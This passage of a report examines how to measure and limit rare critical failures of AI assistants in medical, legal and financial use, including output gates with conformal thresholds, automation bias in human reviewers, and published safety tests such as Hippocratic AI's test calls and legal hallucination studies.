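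| Importance sampling on answers (Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | An altered version and token probabilities from both versions | Normally no |
| Blending two versions (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token probabilities from both versions at every step | Normally no |
| Shifting effort between unfinished answers (Liu and colleagues) | Signals from inside the model | No |

Dorman and colleagues say their method needs only the model's completions, so researchers could use it through a standard connection to a provider. But the provider must also let the firm write the start of an answer for the model to continue. For hallucination, the firm could try a grader's 0-to-100 rating as the gradual score, but the method would then favour whatever the grader mistakes for a hallucination.

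The forecasting method is hard to use when failures are rare and a firm can only count them. In the worked case, the tenth-riskiest of the 1,000 questions had a query risk of about one in a million, so the firm would need millions of answers to that question to see even a few failures. Through a provider, the forecast is practical only when at least ten questions fail often enough to measure, for instance once in 100 answers. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping questions that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. Dropping them too early could exclude a risky question, because one with no failures in 20 answers could still have a query risk of 14%.

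Most such firms do best to spend most of the budget on different real questions, including replayed ones, and to choose more of them from the groups that seem risky. They can then repeat the questions that produced failures or near-failures to find out whether each failure was a rare accident or happens regularly. A firm that needs evidence about much rarer failures could ask the provider to run importance sampling on its questions and return the estimates with the importance weights. It could also build its product on a model with downloadable weights, which would let it use every method in the table.

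## Holding back individual outputs

A vendor may know that its legal assistant invents a precedent in one in 10,000 answers without knowing which one. An output gate tries to predict this by giving each answer a risk score and comparing the score with a threshold.

Suppose the dosing assistant's gate scores each answer's risk from 0 to 100. The nurse immediately sees any answer that scores below 60. Answers from 60 to 95 go to the pharmacist on duty, and for answers above 95 the nurse sees only a message to phone the pharmacy. This works only if dangerous answers get higher scores and the pharmacist notices what is wrong with the ones they review.

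### Scores for a single answer

The easiest score to get is the model's own stated confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on questions about medical images, calls it the most practical option because it doesn't need access to the model's internals, but notes that stated confidence matches accuracy poorly without extra training. A vendor can also use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the question several times and measure how well the answers agree, have a separate grader rate the answer, or check the answer against its sources.

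*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) compares several scores for how safe an answer is, using an eight-billion-parameter model's answers to multiple-choice medical questions. The system wrote eight answers to each question. If they disagreed, it searched medical texts and tried again, for up to eight rounds. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a safer score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5.

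| Score | MedQA (licensing-exam questions) | MMLU-Pro (medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.400 | 0.474 |
| Stated confidence | 0.585 | 0.651 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.602 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among the first eight answers | 0.677 | 0.698 |
| Spread of the first eight answers | 0.681 | 0.703 |
| Record of how agreement formed | 0.696 | 0.704 |

The last score combines 34 measurements from the system's logs, such as how often the leading answer changed, but it barely improves on the simple spread of answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, it rates the wrong one as more reliable about 30% of the time.

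Checking whether repeated answers agree can't catch a mistake the model makes every time. All eight initial answers agreed on 746 MedQA questions, and they were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert questions, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues challenged unanimous answers by finding documents that supported a different option and asking again. Across three sets of questions, the system changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. It changed none when told to play devil's advocate without seeing any documents, so the documents seem to have caused the changes. Most wrong answers still did not change, and the challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, longer than writing the original answers.

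A score that works on one kind of question may fail on another. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested 27 scores on open-ended diagnoses. With the same model, one score based on token probabilities reached 0.766 on exam cases but 0.501, no better than guessing, on synthetic consultations. In one wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", the model's uncertainty was very high at the first token, "Ant". The rest of the phrase was almost certain after that token, so the average probability was 0.754, which hid the initial uncertainty. Agreement between repeated answers can also mislead. A model told only that a patient has a fever may answer "flu" every time, because flu is common in its training data.

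Ren and colleagues had more success with a score based on the evidence for a diagnosis. It is calculated by sorting the symptoms expected for that diagnosis into those the patient has, those the patient's account contradicts and those not mentioned. In their example, a patient has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and a diagnosis of appendicitis gets a confidence of only 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms are missing. On the synthetic consultations, this score beat the average of the other 27 by 0.129 on the scale used in the table.

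Checking citations also helps catch wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked physicians whether the sources cited by an AI assistant supported its answers to 192 dermatology questions. The assistant was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found at least one supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. Holding back every answer without such support would have stopped 13 of the 24 wrong answers, along with 25 right ones. Physicians judged the citations in this study, so a program might do worse.

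A separate grader can also supply the score, but its accuracy in a release evaluation may overstate its accuracy in live use, where it usually has no reference answer. Combining scores may not add much. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) found that a combined score ranked errors only slightly better than single scores did. None of these comparisons measured critical failures separately, so a wrong answer about a rash counted as much as one that could kill somebody. A vendor therefore still has to test each score on its own examples of critical failures.

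### Setting the threshold from labelled answers

*Conformal risk control* chooses the threshold from labelled examples so that the expected loss on the next answer stays below a target, $\alpha$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control*. For a gate, experts first label $n$ answers drawn from ordinary use. At any threshold $t$, an answer has a loss of 1 if it is a critical failure that the gate would release, and 0 otherwise. If $\hat R(t)$ is the average loss, the vendor picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

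$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(t)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

Suppose experts label 1,999 answers and find 20 critical failures, and the target is 0.5%.

| Gate holds back scores of | Failures released | Acceptable answers held back | Left side of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no gate) | 20 | 0 | 1.05% |
| 80 or more | 14 | 30 | 0.75% |
| 60 or more | 9 | 110 | 0.50% |
| 40 or more | 4 | 400 | 0.25% |

Of these four options, the vendor should choose 60. The gate then stops 11 of the 20 failures and holds back 110 acceptable answers.

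If the vendor also had a label for the next answer, it could choose the loosest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ answers was at most $\alpha$. Each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to come last if the next one is drawn from the same mix as the others, so the expected loss on the last one would also be at most $\alpha$. The vendor doesn't have that label, so it assumes the worst possible loss, 1. This can only make the gate stricter, and a stricter gate never releases more failures, so the rule still keeps the expected loss at or below $\alpha$.

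The extra $1/(n+1)$ sets a minimum number of examples. Even if the gate would release none of the labelled failures, the left side is still $1/(n+1)$, so a target of 0.1% requires $n$ to be at least 999. With 998 examples, the vendor must hold back every output to follow the rule. With 1,999, the gate may release one of the labelled failures, and with 9,999 it may release nine.

The loss can be any number from 0 to 1, so a vendor could give a moderate harm a loss of 0.2. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) applies a related method to AI-written radiology reports, and calculates the loss by comparing the AI's report with an expert's on 14 medical conditions. *CORA* (2026) applies the rule above to AI agents that operate phone apps, using the gate to decide whether to carry out each action.

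### What the guarantee leaves out

The 999 examples are a third of the 2,995 clean cases needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, because conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains, for a closely related rule, that the standard correction keeps the risk below the target only on average over all the sets of examples that a vendor might have drawn.

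Suppose many vendors each label 999 answers and choose the loosest threshold that releases none of the failures. If no two answers have the same score and the systems fail more than 0.3% of the time without a gate, about 37% of the vendors will have a gate that releases critical failures in more than 0.1% of answers. For about 5% of the vendors, the rate will be above 0.3%. A vendor that wants 95% confidence that its own gate keeps the rate at or below 0.1% still needs 2,995 examples.

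The guarantee is also an average over all users. If 5% of questions are about premature babies and every released failure is in that group, an overall failure rate of 0.1% means a failure rate of 2% for those questions. The vendor can set a separate threshold for them, but a 0.1% target then needs at least 999 labelled examples from that group alone.

If the questions change, the guarantee no longer holds. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's usual error rate was above the target. The gate and a version that continually adjusted its threshold each missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A monitor that received the true label for every answer certified none of the 16, so it gave no false assurance. Most vendors could not label every answer in live use, but they can label a recent sample and reset the threshold.

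The rule limits released failures as a share of all answers, which can't rise as the gate gets stricter. But a stricter gate can increase the failure rate among released answers if the additional answers it holds back are all good. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise as the gate gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to procedures whose threshold changes little when one example is added or removed.

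Finally, the guarantee covers only the failures that the labels identify. If pharmacists miss an omission when labelling answers, the gate can release similar omissions and still meet its target. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI-written database queries, cites work showing that changing the definition of a correct answer can also change which risk score ranks best.

### A gate for medical exam questions

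Wang and colleagues used a related method, called Learn-then-Test, to limit the error rate among the answers their gate released. They set a limit of 15% for the MedQA questions where all eight first answers agreed. The gate held back 45% of those answers, and 9.0% of the rest were wrong, a modest improvement on the 13.4% error rate without a gate.

With a larger set of labelled questions, the gate could release 89% of answers under the same limit. The larger set also made a 10% limit possible, but the gate released only 22% of answers at that limit. These limits are at least 100 times looser than 0.1%. The researchers also haven't tested the method on free-text answers.

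Some of this cost is unavoidable. If a system's usual error rate is $\mu$ and the rate among released answers must not exceed $\alpha$, Kotte shows that the gate has to hold back at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of all answers, however good its score is. Reducing an error rate of 24% to 10% means holding back at least 15.6%. For rare failures the minimum is tiny. Going from 1% to 0.1% could take as little as 0.9%, if the score ranked every failure above every good answer.

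In practice, gates hold back good answers mostly because the score ranks them badly. *IntroConformal* (2026) compared three scores for AI-written statements about images, with the same 10% target. The gate withheld 25%, 57% or 64%, depending on the score. A vendor whose gate withholds too many good answers may therefore gain more from improving the score than from finding a better way to set the threshold.

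### When a person checks the flagged answers

Sending an answer to a pharmacist helps only if she notices the error. In the example with 100,000 answers and 1,000 critical failures, the gate flags 900 of the failures. If reviewers catch 80% of those, they stop 720 and approve 180. The gate misses the other 100, so 280 failures still reach customers. Even if the gate flagged every failure, the same reviewers would still approve 200.

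Whether 80% is realistic depends heavily on the task. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

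Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer each question before they saw the AI's answer. In 48 cases the physician was right and the AI was wrong, and physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these (65%). When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation did. The numbers are small, and the more convincing citations may have come with harder questions. Still, the results suggest that a citation check and a human reviewer may miss the same errors, since both can fail when a source seems to support a wrong answer. A reviewer deciding whether to hold back an output may do worse than these physicians, because she normally sees the AI's answer before forming her own.

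*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in an experiment with 27 radiologists. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The setting was unusually misleading because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

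Experts resisted bad advice much better in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings became less accurate because a pathologist adopted its error. The pathologists could examine the tissue images themselves. A reviewing pharmacist, like a grader, needs the child's record and the drug reference.

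Warnings can help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave some physicians a red, amber or green signal beside each ChatGPT suggestion, based on accuracy ratings from three other models. They also told these physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. In a trial with 72 physicians and planted errors in half of the cases, this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the signal rather than the accuracy figure.

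### Rare alarms and hurried reviewers

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications and found that people become more inclined to answer "nothing there", although their ability to tell targets from other objects doesn't clearly change. Professional experience made no clear difference. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than the published one, since small studies tended to report larger effects.

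These experiments used images, so the figures may not apply to reading text. If the effect also occurs with text, it is a good reason to use a gate instead of asking a pharmacist to read everything. In the 100,000-answer example, failures make up 1% of all answers but 15% of flagged ones. But the benefit shrinks as the product improves. If the failure rate falls to 0.1% and the gate's accuracy stays the same, fewer than 2% of flagged answers are real failures, and the reviewers may become less watchful.

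Adding known failures to the queue can counteract this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays containing a T among 250 ordinary ones, and told the students afterwards where the T was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. The benefit depended on how closely the extra targets resembled the real ones, so planted decimal-point errors may not help a pharmacist notice missing warnings. Airports already use a similar system that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them.

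Telling reviewers the result of every case might make them more likely to miss failures. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people were more biased towards answering "nothing there" when they got feedback after each trial, perhaps because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

Reviewers may also have too little time. At 10,000 answers a day, the example gate would send them about 585. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 12 full-time pharmacists. If the hospital has only four, each answer gets just over three minutes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time limits on 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. Bad advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors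 larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. Caruso and colleagues found no clear effect of time limits on the bias towards "nothing there". The evidence on haste is mixed, but it doesn't support assuming that three minutes is enough.

### The cost of good answers held back

The example gate stops 900 failures but also holds back 4,950 good answers. Reading those good answers takes a pharmacist 825 hours, while nurses wait. Some will phone a colleague, and others may guess the dose. If the gate blocks an answer telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, it may cause a death. The vendor should therefore count a dangerous delay or refusal as a critical failure of the whole product, and replace a blocked answer with a safe instruction rather than an apology.

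False alarms can also lead to unnecessary treatment. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists, warns that when software wrongly detects a blood clot in the lungs, patients can get extra scans and blood thinners they don't need.

Suppose a critical failure does 1,000 times as much harm as holding back one good answer. If holding an answer back always prevented the harm, doing so would be worthwhile whenever the chance of failure was above one in 1,000. If reviewers catch only 80% of failures, the chance has to be above one in 800. This calculation needs a probability of failure, and a risk score of 60 out of 100 can't be used as one until the vendor has checked what share of answers with that score actually fail. The harm from delay also differs between uses, since an hour's wait matters little for a contract review but a great deal during resuscitation.

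### Testing the gate and the system together

The vendor needs to test the gate and the reviewers together, because multiplying their separate figures can give the wrong combined failure rate. It needs new questions for this test, because it chose the threshold to suit the answers it already had. It should run them through the complete product, including the reviewers, and record what reaches the user and how long that takes. Experts should then label both the released answers and those held back.

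The test should include whatever happens after the gate blocks an answer. Suppose the assistant automatically writes a new answer after each block, and one question makes it fail on every attempt. If the gate has an independent 10% chance of missing each failure, the chance that at least one gets through within three attempts is 27%. Users can have the same effect by rewording a blocked question until they get an answer.

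With 2,995 new questions and the accuracy in the example, the gate would flag only about 175 answers for review, including about 27 real failures. Twenty-seven failures are too few to measure the reviewers well, since a catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Planting 100 known failures would narrow the margin to about eight points. The vendor should spread these over several weeks of ordinary work, because reviewers will be unusually alert if all 100 are planted in one afternoon. It should also make sure that none of them can reach a patient.

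## What tests of medical, legal and financial systems have found

Few published tests give the rate at which a product's answers would seriously harm somebody, which is the figure a hospital or law firm would most want. Most give an average score or an error rate that counts trivial and dangerous mistakes alike. Medicine has the best evidence, including one test with hundreds of thousands of calls, although the vendor ran it.

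### Severe errors in medical advice

In mid-2026, Wu and colleagues tested 24 AI systems on their consultation cases, which came from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted dangerously to an infusion, and her doctor asked whether she could have the next one. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling it, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with extra drugs to dampen the reaction. Tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates.

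The test's 1,100 questions consist of 100 cases and ten variants of each, which differ only in details that shouldn't affect the advice. Results for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the formula for related cases, the 1,100 answers are therefore worth only about 116 to 183 independent ones. The 95% interval for the best system's true rate on cases like these would be about 2% to 4% if all 1,100 answers were independent, but it is about 1% to 8% with 116. Wu and colleagues allow for this clustering in their intervals.

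These figures also don't measure how often the systems would cause severe harm in a clinic. Physicians chose the cases from a pool of 4,356 consultations for their detail and clinical significance, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as real-world event rates. The language model that graded the answers agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but it was strict about omissions. For some products, researchers also typed in the 100 basic cases by hand, as a doctor would. Wherever both results existed, the products scored lower this way than through the automated connection. The products may have changed in the weeks between the two rounds, but the lower scores are a good reason to test a product the way its users use it.

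In a newer trial, blinded clinicians rated an AI agent that helps patients prepare for appointments. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports safety and appropriateness ratings above 90% at all five steps of the preparation. At one step, gathering background information, the agent's safety rating was 94.2%, compared with 100% in the other arm. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests the groups were small, probably no more than about 100 conversations each. A trial of that size can't distinguish a system that never fails seriously from one that does so once in 50 conversations.

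*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which older models gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions, depending on the model. The 95% interval is about 2.5% to 9% for the best model and 9% to 18% for the worst. The 222 questions are enough to show that unsafe answers were common, but far too few to show that a better model almost never gives them.

### A vendor's 300,000 test calls

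Hippocratic AI sells a system that phones patients, for example to prepare them for a procedure or follow up on a long-term illness. It doesn't diagnose patients. Before putting it into use, the company had 6,527 American clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, hold 306,965 test conversations with it. The company's own report, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), describes three stages of grading. The clinician on the call flagged any safety concern, the company's nurses decided whether it was valid and how serious it was, and independent physicians settled the complex cases.

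The company changed the system as results came in and tested four versions. Correct advice rose from about 80% of calls to 99.58%. Advice with a risk of severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%, and advice with a risk of death fell from 0.05% to 0.00%.

The 306,965 calls cover all four versions, so that total can't be used as the sample size for the last one. The width of the published 95% interval for correct advice, 99.53% to 99.63%, suggests that the last version was tested on about 64,000 calls. If none of those calls contained a severe error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe errors is about one in 21,000. That is strong evidence by the standards of this field, since ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without one.

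The bound depends on the testers noticing every severe error. If they noticed only half, it would be about one in 11,000. They were most likely to miss omissions, and the review stages the report describes dealt with concerns that somebody had already flagged. The patients were also played by clinicians. A nurse pretending to have chest pain knows which symptoms matter and will probably mention them, while a frightened patient may talk about indigestion. Each clinician made 47 calls on average, and calls by the same person probably resemble one another, so the sample provides less information than the same number of independent calls would.

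Another account of the test, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, reports slightly different figures of 6,234 clinicians and 99.38% correct advice for the final version. The difference of 0.2 percentage points in correct advice is four times the margin of error in the company's later report, so chance doesn't explain it. The two accounts may use different sets of calls or different rules for what counts as correct. Both report that severe errors fell to 0.00%.

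The company has since released newer versions. For Polaris 4, Mukherjee and colleagues report errors in 0.1% of real calls, none of them harmful. If that rate applies to the more than ten million calls they mention, the system made about 10,000 errors, all harmless. That would be surprising, because in the test before release about a fifth of the incorrect advice carried a risk of at least minor harm. The new version may be much safer, or the graders of live calls, which include language models, may miss harm that a clinician on the line would notice. An outside team could settle this by having clinicians listen to a random sample of recordings.

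Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* now reports a total of more than 725,000 test calls. More calls across versions help find faults, but a hospital should ask how many tested the version it would buy.

### Ninety-nine safe answers in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, introduced a tool called AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians could click a button to get a language model's comments on their notes for the current patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early safety audit of 100 randomly chosen cases. One had too little documentation to judge. Penda's quality team scored the other 99 responses on a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), and none scored below 3.

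The audit found no unsafe responses among 99, so the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe responses runs from zero to $1-0.05^{1/99}$, or 3.0%. Clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits, and the clinics see about 1,000 patients a day, so 600 uses a day is a reasonable guess. The table shows the audit's likely result at three rates of unsafe responses.

| True rate of unsafe responses | Chance that the audit finds none | Unsafe responses a day at 600 uses |
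|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 37% | 6 |
| 3% | 5% | 18 |

The audit makes it unlikely that the tool was giving dozens of unsafe responses a day, but it doesn't show whether the tool was giving six a day or none. It was a sensible first check, and Korom and colleagues say it gave Penda's team the confidence to keep developing and testing the tool.

In January 2025, Penda replaced this version with one that runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. This was in effect a new release candidate, so the old audit provides little evidence about its failure rate. Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, then studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with about half of the clinicians using the tool. Independent physicians who rated records of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

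The clinics' safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. If about 20,000 of the visits involved the tool, the rule of three puts the upper bound at about one such case in 6,700 visits. This assumes that staff would have recognised and reported every case. It also leaves out the most likely harm from a safety net, which is that a clinician relaxes after seeing a mistaken green signal and misses an error she would otherwise have caught. Nobody would describe that as advice that actively caused harm, so it may not appear in the reports.

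In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Grading by language models showed a larger benefit than grading by physicians. Treatment errors fell by 22% when GPT-4.1 graded them, compared with 13% when physicians did. GPT-4.1 and the model in the tool both came from OpenAI, so similar criteria for good treatment may explain part of the difference.

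### The worst of several answers

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, consists of 5,000 invented but realistic health conversations. GPT-4.1 grades the responses using criteria from 262 doctors in 60 countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports an average score of 0.60 for OpenAI's o3 model and 0.32 for GPT-4o. OpenAI has since added a harder set of clinical tasks, HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

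HealthBench also has a *worst-of-k* score, which is meant to show how bad a model's answers can get. The model answers each question several times, and only the lowest score among $k$ answers counts. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) gives the formula for a test with $M$ cases as

$$\text{Worst@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min\bigl(k\text{ scores drawn at random from }R_j\bigr),$$

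where $R_j$ is the set of scores for all the saved answers to case $j$. Suppose a model answers one question ten times, and nine answers score 80 and one scores 20. The average is 74. A random five of the ten include the bad answer half the time, so the worst-of-5 score is 50 on average. The worst-of-10 score is 20.

A model's worst score over $k$ attempts usually falls a long way as $k$ grows. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had each model answer 60 clinical cases ten times. The worst-of-10 score was about a third below the starting score for MedGPT, a specialised medical model, and two thirds below it for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

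These results are good evidence that a model can give a poor answer to a question it has just answered well, but weak evidence about critical failures. If a model's ten answers score from 60 to 90 because some are more thorough than others, the worst-of-10 score is 60 even though none is dangerous. Averaging over thousands of conversations can also hide a single fatal answer.

The samples are also small for finding rare failures. Sixty cases with ten answers each give 600 answers. If one answer in 1,000 is a critical failure and failures are independent, there is a 55% chance that the 600 include none. A vendor that has saved repeated answers would learn more about critical failures by counting them than by averaging the lowest scores.

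### Invented text in transcripts

Software that writes up a consultation can fail before the language model receives any text, if the speech-to-text program invents words. In the best-known study, from 2024 and now dated, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 speech recordings through OpenAI's Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that 38% of these inventions were explicitly harmful, because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority.

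That works out at about 50 harmful transcripts, or one in 260, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% if the clips were independent. The estimate is fairly precise, but it isn't a rate for hospitals. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings connected with aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses, and Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses. The study's harm categories also differ from clinical ones, so it can't show how often Whisper would add a drug the doctor never mentioned.

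Silence is a particular problem for Whisper. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Medical consultations may include similar silences when a doctor examines a patient without talking. Testers can easily check for this failure because any text produced from silence is wrong.

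### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

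Some of the fall may be due to late reporting. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if the total and the quarterly figures cover the same courts. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). More than 200 of the older cases must therefore have been added later, and the figures for recent quarters will probably rise too.

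Even a complete count wouldn't give a failure rate. A case enters the database only after a chain of events, so the expected count is

$$N\times p\times u\times d,$$

where $N$ is the number of legal documents that people write with AI, $p$ is the share containing an invention, $u$ is the share of those that someone files without correcting them, and $d$ is the share of those that a court notices and discusses in a decision. With a million documents, $p$ at 1%, $u$ at 10% and $d$ at 40%, the count is 400. With ten million documents and $p$ at 0.1%, it is also 400. Nobody knows $N$, $u$ or $d$. If the count falls, AI tools may be inventing fewer cases, lawyers may be checking more of them, or judges may have tired of writing about the problem.

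The database also can't be used to rank products, because most entries don't identify the tool. A few April 2026 entries involving fabricated cases do name specialist legal tools, including CoCounsel and LexisNexis products. This suggests that lawyers still need to look up citations from paid legal products, although the entries don't show whether the product invented the case or the lawyer got it somewhere else.

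In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), people without a lawyer account for 64% of entries and lawyers or law firms for 18%. Lee similarly warns that these shares don't establish who makes more errors, because courts may examine the two groups differently and nobody has counted how many people in each use AI. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, but Lee still finds the problem significant and had expected the technology to have solved it by now.

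### Legal research tools and their vendors

A test with a known number of questions can give a failure rate. In the 2026 legal research test by Drozdov and colleagues, fewer than half of the answers from Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, met every criterion and had valid citations. The best-known test of commercial legal products is older and its figures are out of date, although UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites them from the 2025 journal version.

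In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested two legal research tools from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan before running them, and reviewed the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65%, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 42%.

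With about 200 questions, the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 23% for the lowest hallucination rate and 27% to 40% for the highest. The sample was large enough to refute LexisNexis's promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" if the promise covers the claims the citations are meant to support. LexisNexis could reply that a link to a real case is not a hallucination, even when the answer misdescribes the case. Magesh and colleagues point out that marketing material often doesn't define "hallucination".

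Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both objected to the study. Its first version had tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI instead of the company's main research product. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the researchers said the company had turned down several requests for access to the main product. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the main product did worse than Ask Practical Law AI, with a hallucination rate of 33%. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also says the first version wrongly applied a Thomson Reuters executive's claim about one product to the other. LexisNexis said its own research showed a lower hallucination rate.

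Thomson Reuters mainly replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). That figure and the researchers' 42% could both be right, because the researchers designed their questions to expose weaknesses. If a tenth of customers' questions were that hard and the product got 42% of them right, it could reach 90% overall by getting about 95% of the others right. But outsiders can't easily check an internal figure. Mike Dahn, the Westlaw executive who wrote the company's reply, encouraged customers to compare products for themselves. Lerner quotes one of the Stanford researchers, Daniel Ho, who argued that companies are responsible for providing evidence when they claim that a system doesn't hallucinate. Ho has the better argument, because a law firm that ran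 200 questions of its own could measure an error rate of 10% fairly well but would learn almost nothing about errors that happen once in 1,000 answers.

A system with 90% accuracy still gives a wrong or incomplete answer to one question in ten. Buyers most need to know how many of those answers would have caused a client to lose a claim, and neither accuracy nor hallucination rates measure this.

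### Company filings and analysts' work

Most published financial scores come from tests on documents that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The *Finance Agent* test has AI agents do the research of a junior analyst on these filings. In *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), the best model, OpenAI's o3, was right on 46.8% of tasks. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) cites a later score of 60.0% for GPT-5.5, which isn't comparable with the 53.9% it cites for Claude Opus 4.8 on a second version of the test.

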